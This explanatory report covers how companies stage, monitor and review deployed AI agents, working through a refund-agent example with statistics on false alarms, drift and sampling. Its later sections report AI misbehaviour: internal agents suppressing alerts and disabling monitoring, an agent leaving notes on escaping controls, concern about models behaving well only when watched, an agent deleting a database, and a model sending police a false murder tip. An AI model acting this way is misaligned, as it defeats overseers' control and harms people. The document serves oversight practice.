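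| Tested rollback | A drill in which payments stop within a minute and clerks receive every open request |

Stopping a stage should be easier than expanding it, because a needless stop usually delays the release by a few days, while a needless expansion can do far more harm. Some stops can be automatic. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on agent safety, recommends rollback triggers such as alerts about leaked data and unusual patterns of tool calls.

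The minimum duration stops a team from expanding the release after one good week. Customers need time to notice a wrong refusal and complain, and weekends may bring different requests. A month in spring won't include the returns that follow Christmas, so the owner may want to stay at 50% until January.

Lonkar also points out that the agent shouldn't change during a stage. If engineers rewrite its instructions in the third week, the results from the first two weeks come from a different system. Rollback must restore everything that changed. If an agent has saved a wrong note about a customer in its memory, restoring its old instructions won't remove the note.

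Companies sometimes release software in stages but not changes to settings. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, already put its software updates through health checks, but in each of two outages in late 2025, a configuration change reached its whole network in seconds. In May 2026, Cloudflare announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages, including making configuration changes safer. The refund policy in the agent's instructions is also a setting, and one wrong line could affect every customer at once.

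### Why daily checks cause false alarms

Suppose the agent and the clerks wrongly refuse the same share of valid claims. The shop calculates a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates and raises an alarm if the interval excludes zero. If the shop checks once, on a date fixed in advance, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If a company checks its figures every day for a month and stops at the first alarm, it has 30 chances of a false alarm. Each day's figures include all the earlier ones, so the total risk is lower than the 79% that 30 independent checks would give, but it is still more than a quarter. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) shows that the risk can more than double by 10,000 observations. Someone who checks after every observation and continues indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

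Lindon and colleagues measured the effect of repeated looks by simulating 100 comparisons between two identical versions. They ran a test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One ordinary test raised false alarms in 64 of the comparisons, and another did so in 57. A *sequential test*, which allows for repeated looks, raised none.

A sequential test keeps the chance of a false alarm at *any* look, added up over the whole stage, to 5%. One common version, which Johari and colleagues adapted for A/B tests, calculates a ratio after each observation:

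ratio = probability of the data if there is a difference ÷ probability of the data if there is none

The size of the difference is unknown, so the top line of the ratio is an average over many possible sizes. The test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20. If there is no difference, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays only fair games. The gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long they play.

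With the method that Lindon and colleagues use, the margin of error is about twice as wide as for a test that checks the data only once, so the same precision takes roughly four times as many observations. But the company can stop as soon as a large fault appears. At Netflix, the method took about 65 seconds to detect a release that slowed the start of videos and about 11 seconds to detect one that prevented some from playing. The older tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. The shop can't expect such speed, since its agent would handle only about 33 requests a day at 1% of traffic.

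Two other papers support the method. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequential method that Adobe offers its customers and checked on thousands of real experiments. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and tested the results after every ten respondents. Ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms, while sequential tests kept the false alarm rate below 5%.

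Checking results repeatedly can also make a system seem better than it is. A team that checks daily and expands on the first day the agent looks significantly better than the clerks will often expand an agent that is no better. This error is more dangerous than a false alarm because it leads people to stop checking instead of investigating.

The shop doesn't need a sequential test for errors it can observe directly, such as sending one customer another's address. It can look for such cases as often as it likes. It should also compare more than averages. Lindon and colleagues note that a release can leave the average waiting time unchanged while a few viewers wait much longer, and those viewers are the most likely to leave.

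### Faults that a staged release misses

Anthropic has published two accounts of faults that got past its early checks. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, when the company already tried changes on small canary groups. One fault initially sent 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

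Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three faults in the company's coding agent and says part of the problem was that too few staff used the same version as the public. One fault made Claude forget its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions left idle for over an hour. It passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company now plans to have more staff use the public version. It will also add gradual rollouts and *soak periods*, in which a change runs for some time before wider release, for any change that might make the model less capable.

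Employees and volunteers tend to know more about a product than the public does and to be more forgiving of its faults. A company can correct for this by using them only in the first stage and choosing later users at random. It can also include extra people from small groups. At 1% of traffic, the refund agent receives only about 50 requests in Spanish a month, so the shop could send it a larger share of the Spanish requests and have a clerk check every answer.

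Slow harms are harder to detect. A customer wrongly denied a refund may shop elsewhere without complaining, and the loss would appear in sales figures months after the rollout ended. To measure such losses, a company can keep a *holdout*, a random 5% of customers whom clerks continue to serve for a year, and compare how much each group buys. This costs wages, but it also keeps a few clerks in practice in case the company has to stop using the agent.

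Lonkar warns that rolling back to an earlier version doesn't undo what an agent has already done to the outside world. During the early stages, the shop can make some actions reversible, for instance by holding each payment for a day so that it can cancel a bad batch. But it can't take back an address once a stranger has read it, so it must limit the agent's access before the first stage begins.

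### Is it fair to the first users?

The customers in the 1% bear a risk that they probably didn't choose and may not know about. The usual reply is that somebody has to be first, and that releasing the agent to everyone would expose more people to the same faults. Customers outside the trial still face mistakes by clerks, and they wait longer for any benefits.

This reply is sound if the shop has good reason to think the agent is at least as safe as the clerks. It doesn't justify trying an agent on customers to save money on tests the company could have run without them. A useful rule is never to give 1% of customers a system the company would refuse to give to all of them on the same evidence.

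People may object to an experiment even when they accept both of the options it compares. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found this in 2019 for policies in areas such as health care and technology. But Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn reported in 2020 that people disliked a company's experiment no more than they disliked the worst option in it. If they are right, a company can best avoid outrage by making sure the worst option is acceptable.

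Asking for volunteers would secure consent but give the shop unrepresentative users. A reasonable compromise is to choose customers at random, tell them that an agent is handling their request, and let them switch to a clerk. IMDA recommends telling users what an agent may do and how it uses their data, and giving them a human contact if they are dissatisfied with a decision. The shop should record who switches, because otherwise the agent's results will cover only the customers who chose to stay with it.

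A company can also protect its first users better than later ones. During the first stage, the 50 hours the shop already sets aside each month for checks would cover every decision, so it could correct each wrong refusal within days. If faults still get through, the company can compensate people without waiting for complaints, as Anthropic did in April when it reset all subscribers' usage limits.

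Only the limit on the agent's access protects a customer whose address the agent might disclose to somebody else. That customer may never have asked for a refund or been part of the trial, so neither consent nor a small canary group protects them.

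## How does a company know that a deployed system still works?

A company knows that a deployed system still works only if people regularly recheck a random sample of its real decisions. Automatic measures are faster and cheaper, and they help people decide where else to look, but most of them can't tell a right decision from a wrong one. Once the refund agent handles all the shop's requests, clerks see only the large claims and the appeals, so a fault in its small refunds could continue for months.

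### Six kinds of monitoring

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues treats any measurement of a system that is at least partly in use as monitoring, and divides monitoring into six kinds. The last column gives a measure the shop could use for each kind.

| Kind | Question | Measure for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of wrong decisions in a random sample that clerks recheck |
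| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Share of requests that fail or take more than two minutes |
| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | Share of customers who ask for a clerk after reading the agent's explanation |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Number of messages with hidden instructions that led to a tool call |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and internal rules? | Share of conversations that begin by telling the customer that they are dealing with AI |
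| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people more widely? | Gap in wrong refusals between Spanish and English speakers |

Each kind can go wrong while the others look fine. The agent might answer every customer within seconds and still apply last year's refund policy. Operational figures are the easiest to get because the software already produces them, so a company can end up watching little else. Experts at NIST's workshops called this the *streetlight effect*, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Jönsson and colleagues likewise note that industrial monitoring often neglects fairness and business impact.

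Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. Asking users for their opinion doesn't work well. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Counting how often customers ask for a human clerk avoids this problem, although some will always prefer a person.

Nobody has settled how often to measure. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Jönsson and colleagues suggest weekly reviews of service and safety, monthly reviews of business results and of differences between groups, and quarterly reviews of all systems together. The shop can follow this schedule for most figures, but its software must check payment limits and access to data on every action.

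### Types of drift

A system can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the cases it receives have changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of research on monitoring, distinguishes three types of drift. *Feature drift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, *prediction drift* is a change in the distribution of the system's outputs, and *concept drift* is a change in how likely each output is to be correct for a given input.

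| Type | Example | Visible without knowing the correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature drift | The shop starts selling glassware, and more claims concern damaged goods | Yes |
| Prediction drift | The agent refuses 12% of claims, up from 8% | Yes |
| Concept drift | The shop shortens the return period from 30 days to 14, so a claim on day 20 is no longer valid | No |

The survey also distinguishes natural drift, caused by changes in markets or users, from drift caused by faulty data. If the courier renames a status code and the agent reads every parcel as delivered, refusals will rise just as they might after a wave of fraud. The shop should therefore check its data connections before it changes the agent.

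### Measuring a change in the inputs

Banks have long used the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whose records a credit score was built. It compares the expected share e of each category with the actual share a:

PSI = sum over all categories of (a − e) × ln(a/e)

The two factors always have the same sign, so no category can cancel out another. The index is zero only if every share is unchanged. Suppose that at launch 50% of refund requests concerned unwanted goods, 30% missing parcels and 20% damaged goods, and that six months later the shares are 35%, 30% and 35%.

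| Type of request | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted goods | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Missing parcels | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged goods | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.560 | 0.0839 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.1374 |

The index is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 a moderate change and anything higher a large one. But the rule does not account for sample size. If the shop sorted 200 requests into 20 categories, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.1.

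An index of 0.14 shows that the mix of requests has changed, but not that the agent makes more mistakes. If the agent errs on 2% of claims for unwanted goods, 5% of those for missing parcels and 7.5% of those for damaged goods, the change raises its overall error rate from 4% to 4.8%. If the shares of unwanted and damaged goods had each moved 15 points in the opposite direction, the index would be higher, at about 0.25, but the error rate would have fallen to about 3.2%. If the agent errs equally often on all three types of claim, neither change affects its overall error rate.

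The index can also miss a serious problem. If the shop shortens its return period but forgets to update the agent's instructions, many of the agent's decisions will be wrong, even though the requests may look the same as before. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, describes the same trade-off across the field. Methods that track errors detect a loss of performance directly but need the correct answers, while methods that compare distributions don't need them but may flag changes that don't matter.

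### When the correct answers come late or never

Machine-learning engineers call the correct answer for a case its *label*. The shop gets some labels without extra work when customers appeal, but appeals can take weeks to arrive, and they don't cover customers who give up or whom the agent overpays.

A deployed model can get substantially worse without triggering its monitors, as *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows with a simulated mental-health classifier. The inputs gradually changed until the model's *precision*, the share of the people it flags who really have the condition, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors that worked without labels gave a reliable signal. A monitor that compared predictions with labels raised an alarm soon after the decline began if the labels arrived immediately, and several steps later if they took a week. When labels took months or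 years, which is realistic for mental-health outcomes, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended. The paper uses this result to promote its own method of finding such weaknesses before launch, and one simulated classifier can't show how often label-free monitors fail elsewhere.

A company can get around the delay by measuring an earlier outcome instead. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives the example of hospitals that use readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. The shop could count appeals in the first week, but the count would understate mistakes affecting customers who find writing hard or have little time to argue, because they appeal less often.

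Researchers are also trying to infer errors from the model itself. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that checks whether plausible versions of a model disagree on new cases, and is meant to flag harmful changes while ignoring harmless ones. It did well on image and health data, but its guarantees depend on assumptions about the change, and its detection rate varied between runs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025), a paper from American Express, describes controlling false alarms as extremely challenging when a company repeatedly checks very large datasets and the labels arrive late.

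The dependable way to get labels is to have people decide a sample of cases again. The shop has set aside 50 hours a month for this, enough for 1,000 decisions. To avoid automation bias, the clerk should decide each case before seeing what the agent did. If the agent was wrong in 40 of the 1,000 cases, its error rate is probably between 3% and 5%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a doubling of the error rate within a month, but a rise from 4% to 4.8% could easily go unnoticed.

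The shop can learn more from the same hours by using what the index told it. Clerks could check 500 claims for damaged goods and 500 others. If they find 38 errors in the first group and 17 in the second, the error rates are 7.6% and 3.4%. Damaged goods now make up 35% of requests, so the overall rate is:

0.35 × 7.6% + 0.65 × 3.4% ≈ 4.9%

Dividing the 55 errors by 1,000 would give 5.5%, which is too high because damaged goods are overrepresented in the sample. Within each group, the clerks should still choose cases at random, or they will find only the kinds of mistake they already expect.

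Sampling still can't reliably catch rare errors. If the agent makes 80 expensive errors in 100,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 will contain fewer than one on average. To find these errors, the shop needs records of everything the agent does and software to search them.

### Recording what an agent does

A company can store each input and output of a predictive model. But an agent may take dozens of steps between input and output, and its final answer rarely shows which step went wrong. IMDA recommends monitoring an agent at several layers, including its exchange with the user, its calls to tools and the model's reasoning. Suppose a shop's agent refuses a refund to a customer who says a parcel never arrived. If the log shows that the courier's tracking tool returned "delivered", the shop should contact the courier before it rewrites the agent's instructions.

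Each entry should include the time, the tool, the data sent and received, and the versions of the model, instructions and refund policy in use. Jönsson and colleagues stress the version numbers because the correct answer may arrive weeks later, when the shop is already running a different version. Entries about the same request also need the same request number in every system, because the AI company, the payment provider and the courier each keep their own records, and engineers have to match them to reconstruct what happened. IMDA suggests using existing standards such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing a request from one piece of software to the next.

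The model's written reasoning is useful for finding the cause of a fault, but it is weaker evidence than a record made by another system. An agent may report that it kept a secret it has just disclosed. The shop should therefore take refund amounts from the payment service, not the agent's report. Rao and colleagues also cite the concern that a model could behave well only while it detects monitoring. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the study, highlights methods for detecting such deception as an underexplored area. IMDA also advises ensuring that nobody can delete records of failures.

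### From records to alerts

At 20 steps per request, the refund agent would produce two million log entries a month. Nobody can read them all, so software has to pick out the ones that need attention. IMDA describes three ways to do this.

A *threshold alert* follows a fixed rule, such as alerting when an agent tries to open data it isn't authorized to see or calls the same tool too many times in a minute. These rules are inexpensive and easy to explain, but they catch only problems that somebody foresaw. *Anomaly detection* compares the agent's behaviour with its usual pattern and flags departures from it. It can catch a new kind of fraud, but it may also flag harmless changes, such as the rise in returns after Christmas.

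A company can also use a second model to check the agent's work. This is slower and costs more, but a model can detect when a polite, well-formed reply contains a promise the refund policy doesn't allow. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI used this method to monitor tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's own staff deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

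The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they hadn't. It produced 1,000 alerts in five months, or about seven a day, which is an encouragingly low workload. The match with employees' reports is less encouraging, because employees can report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a failure that looked normal. The absence of severe alerts could mean that there were no severe cases or that the monitor failed to detect them.

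Experts at NIST's workshops complained that it is often unclear what to do when an alert arrives. Jönsson and colleagues recommend a *runbook* for each alert, which names the person responsible, the steps for assessing the problem, and how to switch to a fallback or roll the system back. IMDA says the response should match the risk. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, serious ones may require pausing the agent until a person has looked into the problem, and a catastrophic failure may require shutting the agent down and switching to a fallback.

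| Alert | Method | First action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to open another customer's order | Threshold | Software blocks the call and ends the session; the engineer on call investigates at once |
| More than 30 tool calls on one request | Threshold | Software stops the agent and passes the request to a clerk |
| Refunds for one product reach three times the usual number in an hour | Anomaly detection | Software holds those payments; the system owner or deputy decides within two hours |
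| A reply seems to promise something outside the refund policy | Second model | A clerk reads the conversation the next working day |
| PSI for request types rises above 0.1 | Statistical measure | Clerks recheck extra cases of the type that has grown |

Software can safely take the first step if it is only a pause, but larger changes need a person. Jönsson and colleagues warn that if a system retrains or replaces its own model whenever a metric crosses a threshold, people may later be unable to tell who was responsible for the change or why it happened.

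### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose the refund agent has a serious failure in one request out of 5,000, or 20 times a month. The monitor catches 90% of these failures and wrongly flags only 1% of the requests that went well. It will then raise 18 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones:

share of alerts that are real = 18 / (18 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8%

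A clerk would have to read about 57 alerts to find one real failure. At three minutes each, the alerts would take all 50 hours and leave no time for the random sample.

| Good requests wrongly flagged | False alerts a month | Real alerts | Share that are real | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 18 | 1.8% | 51 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | 18 | 15% | 6 hours |
| 0.01% | 10 | 18 | 64% | 1.4 hours |

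Checking every step makes false alarms much more common. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of steps, independently of one another, about 18% of 20-step requests will trigger at least one false alarm, or about 18,000 requests a month.

False alarms waste hours, and people who have dismissed 50 in a row are likely to dismiss the next alert too, even if it is real. Hospitals had the same problem with the sepsis model, when staff muted repeated alerts and probably silenced some correct ones.

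A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures. A better first step is to use exact rules wherever possible. Ordinary software can check whether an order belongs to the customer who is asking, with hardly any false alarms. For failures that require judgement, the shop could send each alert to a second monitor before a person sees it. If that monitor keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 5% of the false ones, about 16 real and 50 false alerts remain, so about a quarter of the alerts the clerks read are real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, and two copies of the same model will often misread the same conversation.

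The shop also needs to know how many failures the monitor misses. The random sample is too small to measure this, because its 1,000 requests would include a serious failure only about one month in five. Engineers can plant known failures in a copy of the log and count how many the monitor catches, as the shop does to test its human reviewers. The planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so the measured catch rate is best treated as an upper limit.

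### Privacy in monitoring

When a company records more about its system, it also records more about its customers. The refund agent's log contains names, addresses, orders and photographs, and sometimes sensitive details that nobody asked for, such as a customer's explanation that they are returning a dress because of a miscarriage. Engineers, clerks, auditors and a second model may all read the log, and a thief who copied it would get all of this information at once.

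Leaving out personal details protects people but hides some failures. If the shop deletes addresses from the log, it can't see that ten $45 payments went to the same address. A sensible compromise is to replace each address with the same code each time it appears, and to keep the key in a separate store that few people can open. Software can then count payments per code. The log still isn't anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help outsiders identify a user even when the identifier reveals nothing.

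IMDA wants nobody to be able to delete the evidence of a failure, but privacy laws often require companies to delete personal data they no longer need. The EU requires deployers to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's page on deployers' duties. Separate storage helps here too, because the shop can delete a customer's details on schedule and keep the coded record of what the agent did. It can also keep the full text of only the conversations that triggered an alert or belong to the monthly sample, but it then can't search the others for a failure it discovers later.

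### What makes monitoring difficult in practice

Rao and colleagues wanted to record what practitioners find hard. They drafted their categories from an initial 23 papers, partly with suggestions from three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. About 200 outside experts took part in all. They expanded the literature review to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts by theme.

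Their most basic finding is that practitioners have no trusted standards for monitoring. Participants were often unsure what to measure, which tools anyone had vetted, or how much a figure could change before someone should act. This is partly because good measures depend on how the system is used. The share of requests wrongly refused matters for a refund desk but would mean nothing for a coding agent, so it is easier for a general standard to specify how to choose a measure than which measure to use.

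Visibility is poor all along the supply chain. A model developer doesn't learn how a deployer uses its model unless the deployer tells it. The deployer can't see inside the model or know what a vendor's application does with the deployer's data. Companies can't even see all of their own AI use, because employees use AI services on personal accounts. Sharing logs would help, but logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and contracts with business customers may also forbid sharing them.

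Costs and incentives make these problems worse. Monitoring requires computing power and expert staff, and long agent tasks are especially expensive to check. One participant said that vendors have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Companies also have little to gain from reporting their own incidents, since competitors that stay silent look safer. The refund shop faces a small version of this problem every month, because its budget shows the 50 hours of checks but not the mistakes they prevent.

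The study is a good guide to what practitioners worry about, but it can't establish how common each problem is. The participants weren't a random sample, the quotations come from notes instead of recordings, and the literature it covers ends in June 2025, before many companies had much experience with agents. Rao and colleagues also didn't test whether any form of monitoring reduces harm.

### What Article 72 requires

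The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a *post-market monitoring system* in proportion to the technology and its risks, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance for as long as the system exists, and use them to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

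The provider must also include a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. Makers of certain products and some financial institutions may add the new elements to monitoring plans they already have under other EU laws, provided the protection is equivalent.

Deployers must pass on relevant information from their own monitoring to the provider, which gives the provider some of the visibility that NIST's experts found lacking. If the shop bought a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, the vendor would need the monitoring plan, and the shop would have to watch how the tool behaved with its own applicants. If the shop built the tool itself and used it under its own name, it would have both sets of duties. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, in which case Article 72 doesn't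 apply to it.

It is not clear enough when the duty begins. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems in three sections of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 72 is in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a tracker of the law, therefore lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But the postponed sections define which systems are high-risk and set the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor against, so it is hard to see what a regulator could enforce before those sections apply. A company that makes such products would still be prudent to start monitoring now, because it can't recover performance data later if it didn't collect the data at the time.

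## What happens when a system changes or causes harm?

A company should review a system again before any significant change reaches its users. If the system causes harm, the company should stop the harm before looking for the cause. Both need preparation, because the shop cannot train 20 clerks in the hour after its refund agent discloses a customer's address.

### What an approval covers

An approval covers one version of a system in one setting. The owner approved the refund agent based on tests that used a particular model, instructions and tools, and requests from the shop's existing customers. Lonkar points out that an agent's behaviour can change without a new model, because it also depends on the agent's memory, its tools and the logic that coordinates its steps. An agent that saves notes for later can change its own behaviour, so the approval should state what the agent may save.

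| What changes | Example for the refund agent | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor retires the rented model | Full |
| Instructions | An engineer corrects a spelling mistake | Light, if the agent's decisions stay the same |
| Tool or permission | The agent may now issue gift cards | Full |
| Data source | The shop hires a courier with different tracking codes | Full |
| Users | The shop starts selling in Mexico | Full |
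| Law | A new rule gives customers longer to return goods | Full before it takes effect, immediate if it already has |
| Performance | Errors in the monthly sample rise from 4% to 8% | Immediate |

In a *light review*, a second engineer reads the change, software reruns a fixed set of cases, and somebody updates the register. A *full review* repeats the work done before the first launch, including validation, a staged release and the owner's signature. In an *immediate review*, the owner first pauses or restricts the agent, then decides what to test.

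It can be hard to tell which changes need only a light review. IMDA recommends a process for managing changes because small ones can have large effects, especially in complex systems. If an engineer replaces "may" with "should" in a sentence about late returns, the agent might start paying thousands of claims it used to refuse. The engineer is badly placed to judge the edit, so the shop could instead send it to full review if it changes more than a few decisions in the fixed set of cases.

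Small changes can also add up. Suppose the shop accepts any update that raises the rate of wrong refusals by no more than 0.2 percentage points over the previous version. After ten updates, the rate could be two points higher, although every update passed. To prevent this, Lonkar compares each new version with a fixed reference version on every measure the company wants to protect:

new score − reference score ≥ −ε

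Here ε is the largest loss the company will tolerate, set before the test. Ten updates together can then lose no more than ε, apart from measurement error. Lonkar also requires a meaningful improvement over the current version on at least one main objective. This is a good rule for optional updates, but the shop can't apply it when a vendor withdraws the old model.

### When the vendor changes the model

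A vendor can change a model without the deployer doing anything, and sometimes without the deployer knowing. The shop should therefore ask for a fixed version instead of a name that the vendor can point to a newer model. Even a fixed version may behave differently from day to day, as it did when Anthropic misrouted some requests in 2025.

The shop can look for silent changes by running the same 500 stored requests through a copy of the agent every night. Perhaps ten decisions usually differ from the night before, because the model doesn't always answer the same way. If 40 differ, the owner should review the agent immediately, whether or not the vendor has announced a change. This check doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't show whether the change made the decisions worse.

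Suppose the vendor announces it will retire the shop's model on 31 March and recommends a successor with better benchmark scores. The shop runs both models on 10,000 recent requests, and they decide 400 of them differently. An experienced clerk judges those 400 without knowing which model made which decision, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each. The clerk doesn't need to check the other 9,600, because the models agree on them and so they don't affect the comparison.

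The new model is right in 250 of the disputed cases and the old one in 150. Two equally good models would split them about 200 to 200, and chance would rarely move the split beyond 220 to 180. The new model is therefore better, making about 100 fewer errors in 10,000 requests. But it gets 150 requests wrong that the old model got right, or 1,500 a month at the shop's volume. If 60 of the 150 involve gifts, where the person returning the goods isn't the one who paid, the owner could approve the new model for everything else and send gift requests to the clerks. Once engineers have rewritten the instructions, the shop should test them on gift requests that the engineers haven't seen.

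The shop also needs to change its alert settings, because a model that looks up more information before it decides could make more than 30 tool calls on ordinary requests and set off an alert each time. The shop can return to the old model only while the vendor still runs it. If the staged release starts in January, the shop has time to find a serious fault and go back. From April, it can fall back only on the clerks.

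### Responding to an incident

An *incident* is an event in which a deployed system causes harm or nearly does. For example, a customer might write to the shop that the agent's last reply contained a stranger's name and address.

The agent reads the shop's messages and might answer this one itself with a polite apology. Someone has to *detect* the incident, so any complaint about the agent should go straight to a person. That person should be able to declare an incident without proof, because a false alarm does less harm than a day's delay.

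The next step is to *contain* the harm. Revoking the payment credentials would stop payments, but the agent might still be able to send replies, so the owner also needs a way to cut off its messages and its access to orders. Software can contain some incidents faster than people can. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that looks for attempts to leave a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

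Before starting repairs, engineers should *preserve the records*: the logs, the agent's memory, and the exact versions of its model, instructions and tools. The shop should also ask the vendor to keep its own records, since vendors often delete them on a schedule. Agents shouldn't be able to alter any of these records. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

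The shop then has to *tell those affected*. The person whose address it disclosed needs to know what information got out, who received it and whom to call. The shop should also ask the customer who received the address to delete it. It can send both messages before it knows the cause.

To *find the causes*, investigators should ask why the agent could read a stranger's order and why no software checked the reply, rather than stop at "the model made a mistake". They also need to find the other victims. If the fault occurs once in 5,000 requests and began three months ago, the shop has probably disclosed about 60 addresses. Searching saved replies for order numbers that belong to somebody else should find most of them. The owner can lead the response but shouldn't write the only account of the causes, because the owner's approval may be one of them.

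The best *repair* would block the agent's access to other customers' orders rather than add a sentence to its instructions. The shop should then *retest* the agent with the original message, many variations on it and the ordinary tests, in case the repair has broken something else. It should also add the failure to its permanent set of test cases.

Finally, the owner decides whether to *restart or retire* the agent, which can depend on whether the shop would approve it today, knowing what it now knows. If the agent is restarted, it should start with a clean memory, and the shop should keep a copy of the old one for the investigators. In a letter to OpenAI, state attorneys general said that one of its agents had left notes for its own future versions. Some notes explained how to escape the company's controls, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*.

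### The fallback and the end of a system

A fallback needs enough people with current skills, accounts, authority and written procedures. Suppose a clerk takes six minutes to decide a refund request from the beginning. Ten clerks work about 1,600 hours a month and could handle 16,000 requests, less than a sixth of the monthly total. After two weeks without the agent, about 39,000 requests would be waiting. The shop can't simply let them wait, because EU law generally gives it 14 days to refund a customer who cancels an online purchase.

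If half of all requests concern unwanted goods that the warehouse has already scanned back in, software could pay those refunds using an ordinary rule, without a model. The other 50,000 requests would still take 5,000 hours and need 31 clerks. The shop would have to borrow or hire 21 more people, who would need training and accounts before an emergency. A second agent would help only if it ran on a different supplier's model.

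Staff's own skills also fade, which IMDA calls *loss of tradecraft*. Its latest framework covers the effect on business continuity. If the shop made its 5% holdout permanent, about three full-time clerks would stay in practice and could train others. A drill every few months to handle one day's requests by hand would show whether the procedures still match the refund policy.

A company may also retire a system that has never caused harm, perhaps because checking it costs more than it saves. To retire it, staff must revoke every credential, find any systems that depend on it, delete unneeded data, keep necessary records, and update its entry in the register. A forgotten credential can lead to great damage, as when an agent used one to delete PocketOS's database.

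### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model was following instructions in an automated test to think of example tasks on randomly selected web pages and perform them, and one page had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned actions such as logins and purchases but "did not rule out form submissions". A list of forbidden actions will usually have gaps, so it is safer to list what an agent may do on a live website and forbid everything else.

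The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic gives the second date as 8 October. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and about nine more to notify the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had not known about the tip until Anthropic told them. Their website had marked it as spam, so no investigator followed it up.

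Anthropic said it informed the police as soon as it finished its technical review. It may have needed nine days to establish why the model sent the tip, but it could probably have told from the log on the first day that the tip was false. If detectives had been working on the tip, they would have needed to know that more than why the model sent it.

Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published the case and several others. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four categories, including running commands on outside servers and accessing data that required a token or a fee. Some of the actions involved US government websites. Anthropic says it notified every agency concerned and briefed the White House, and it considers the real-world impact minimal.

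Anthropic shut down the test that had produced the tip, added a validation step for future tests and began to change how it trains its models. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This is strong containment that doesn't depend on the model behaving well. The company's other main evidence is weaker. Its new tools blocked every case in the report, but the company already knew those cases when it tested the tools. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

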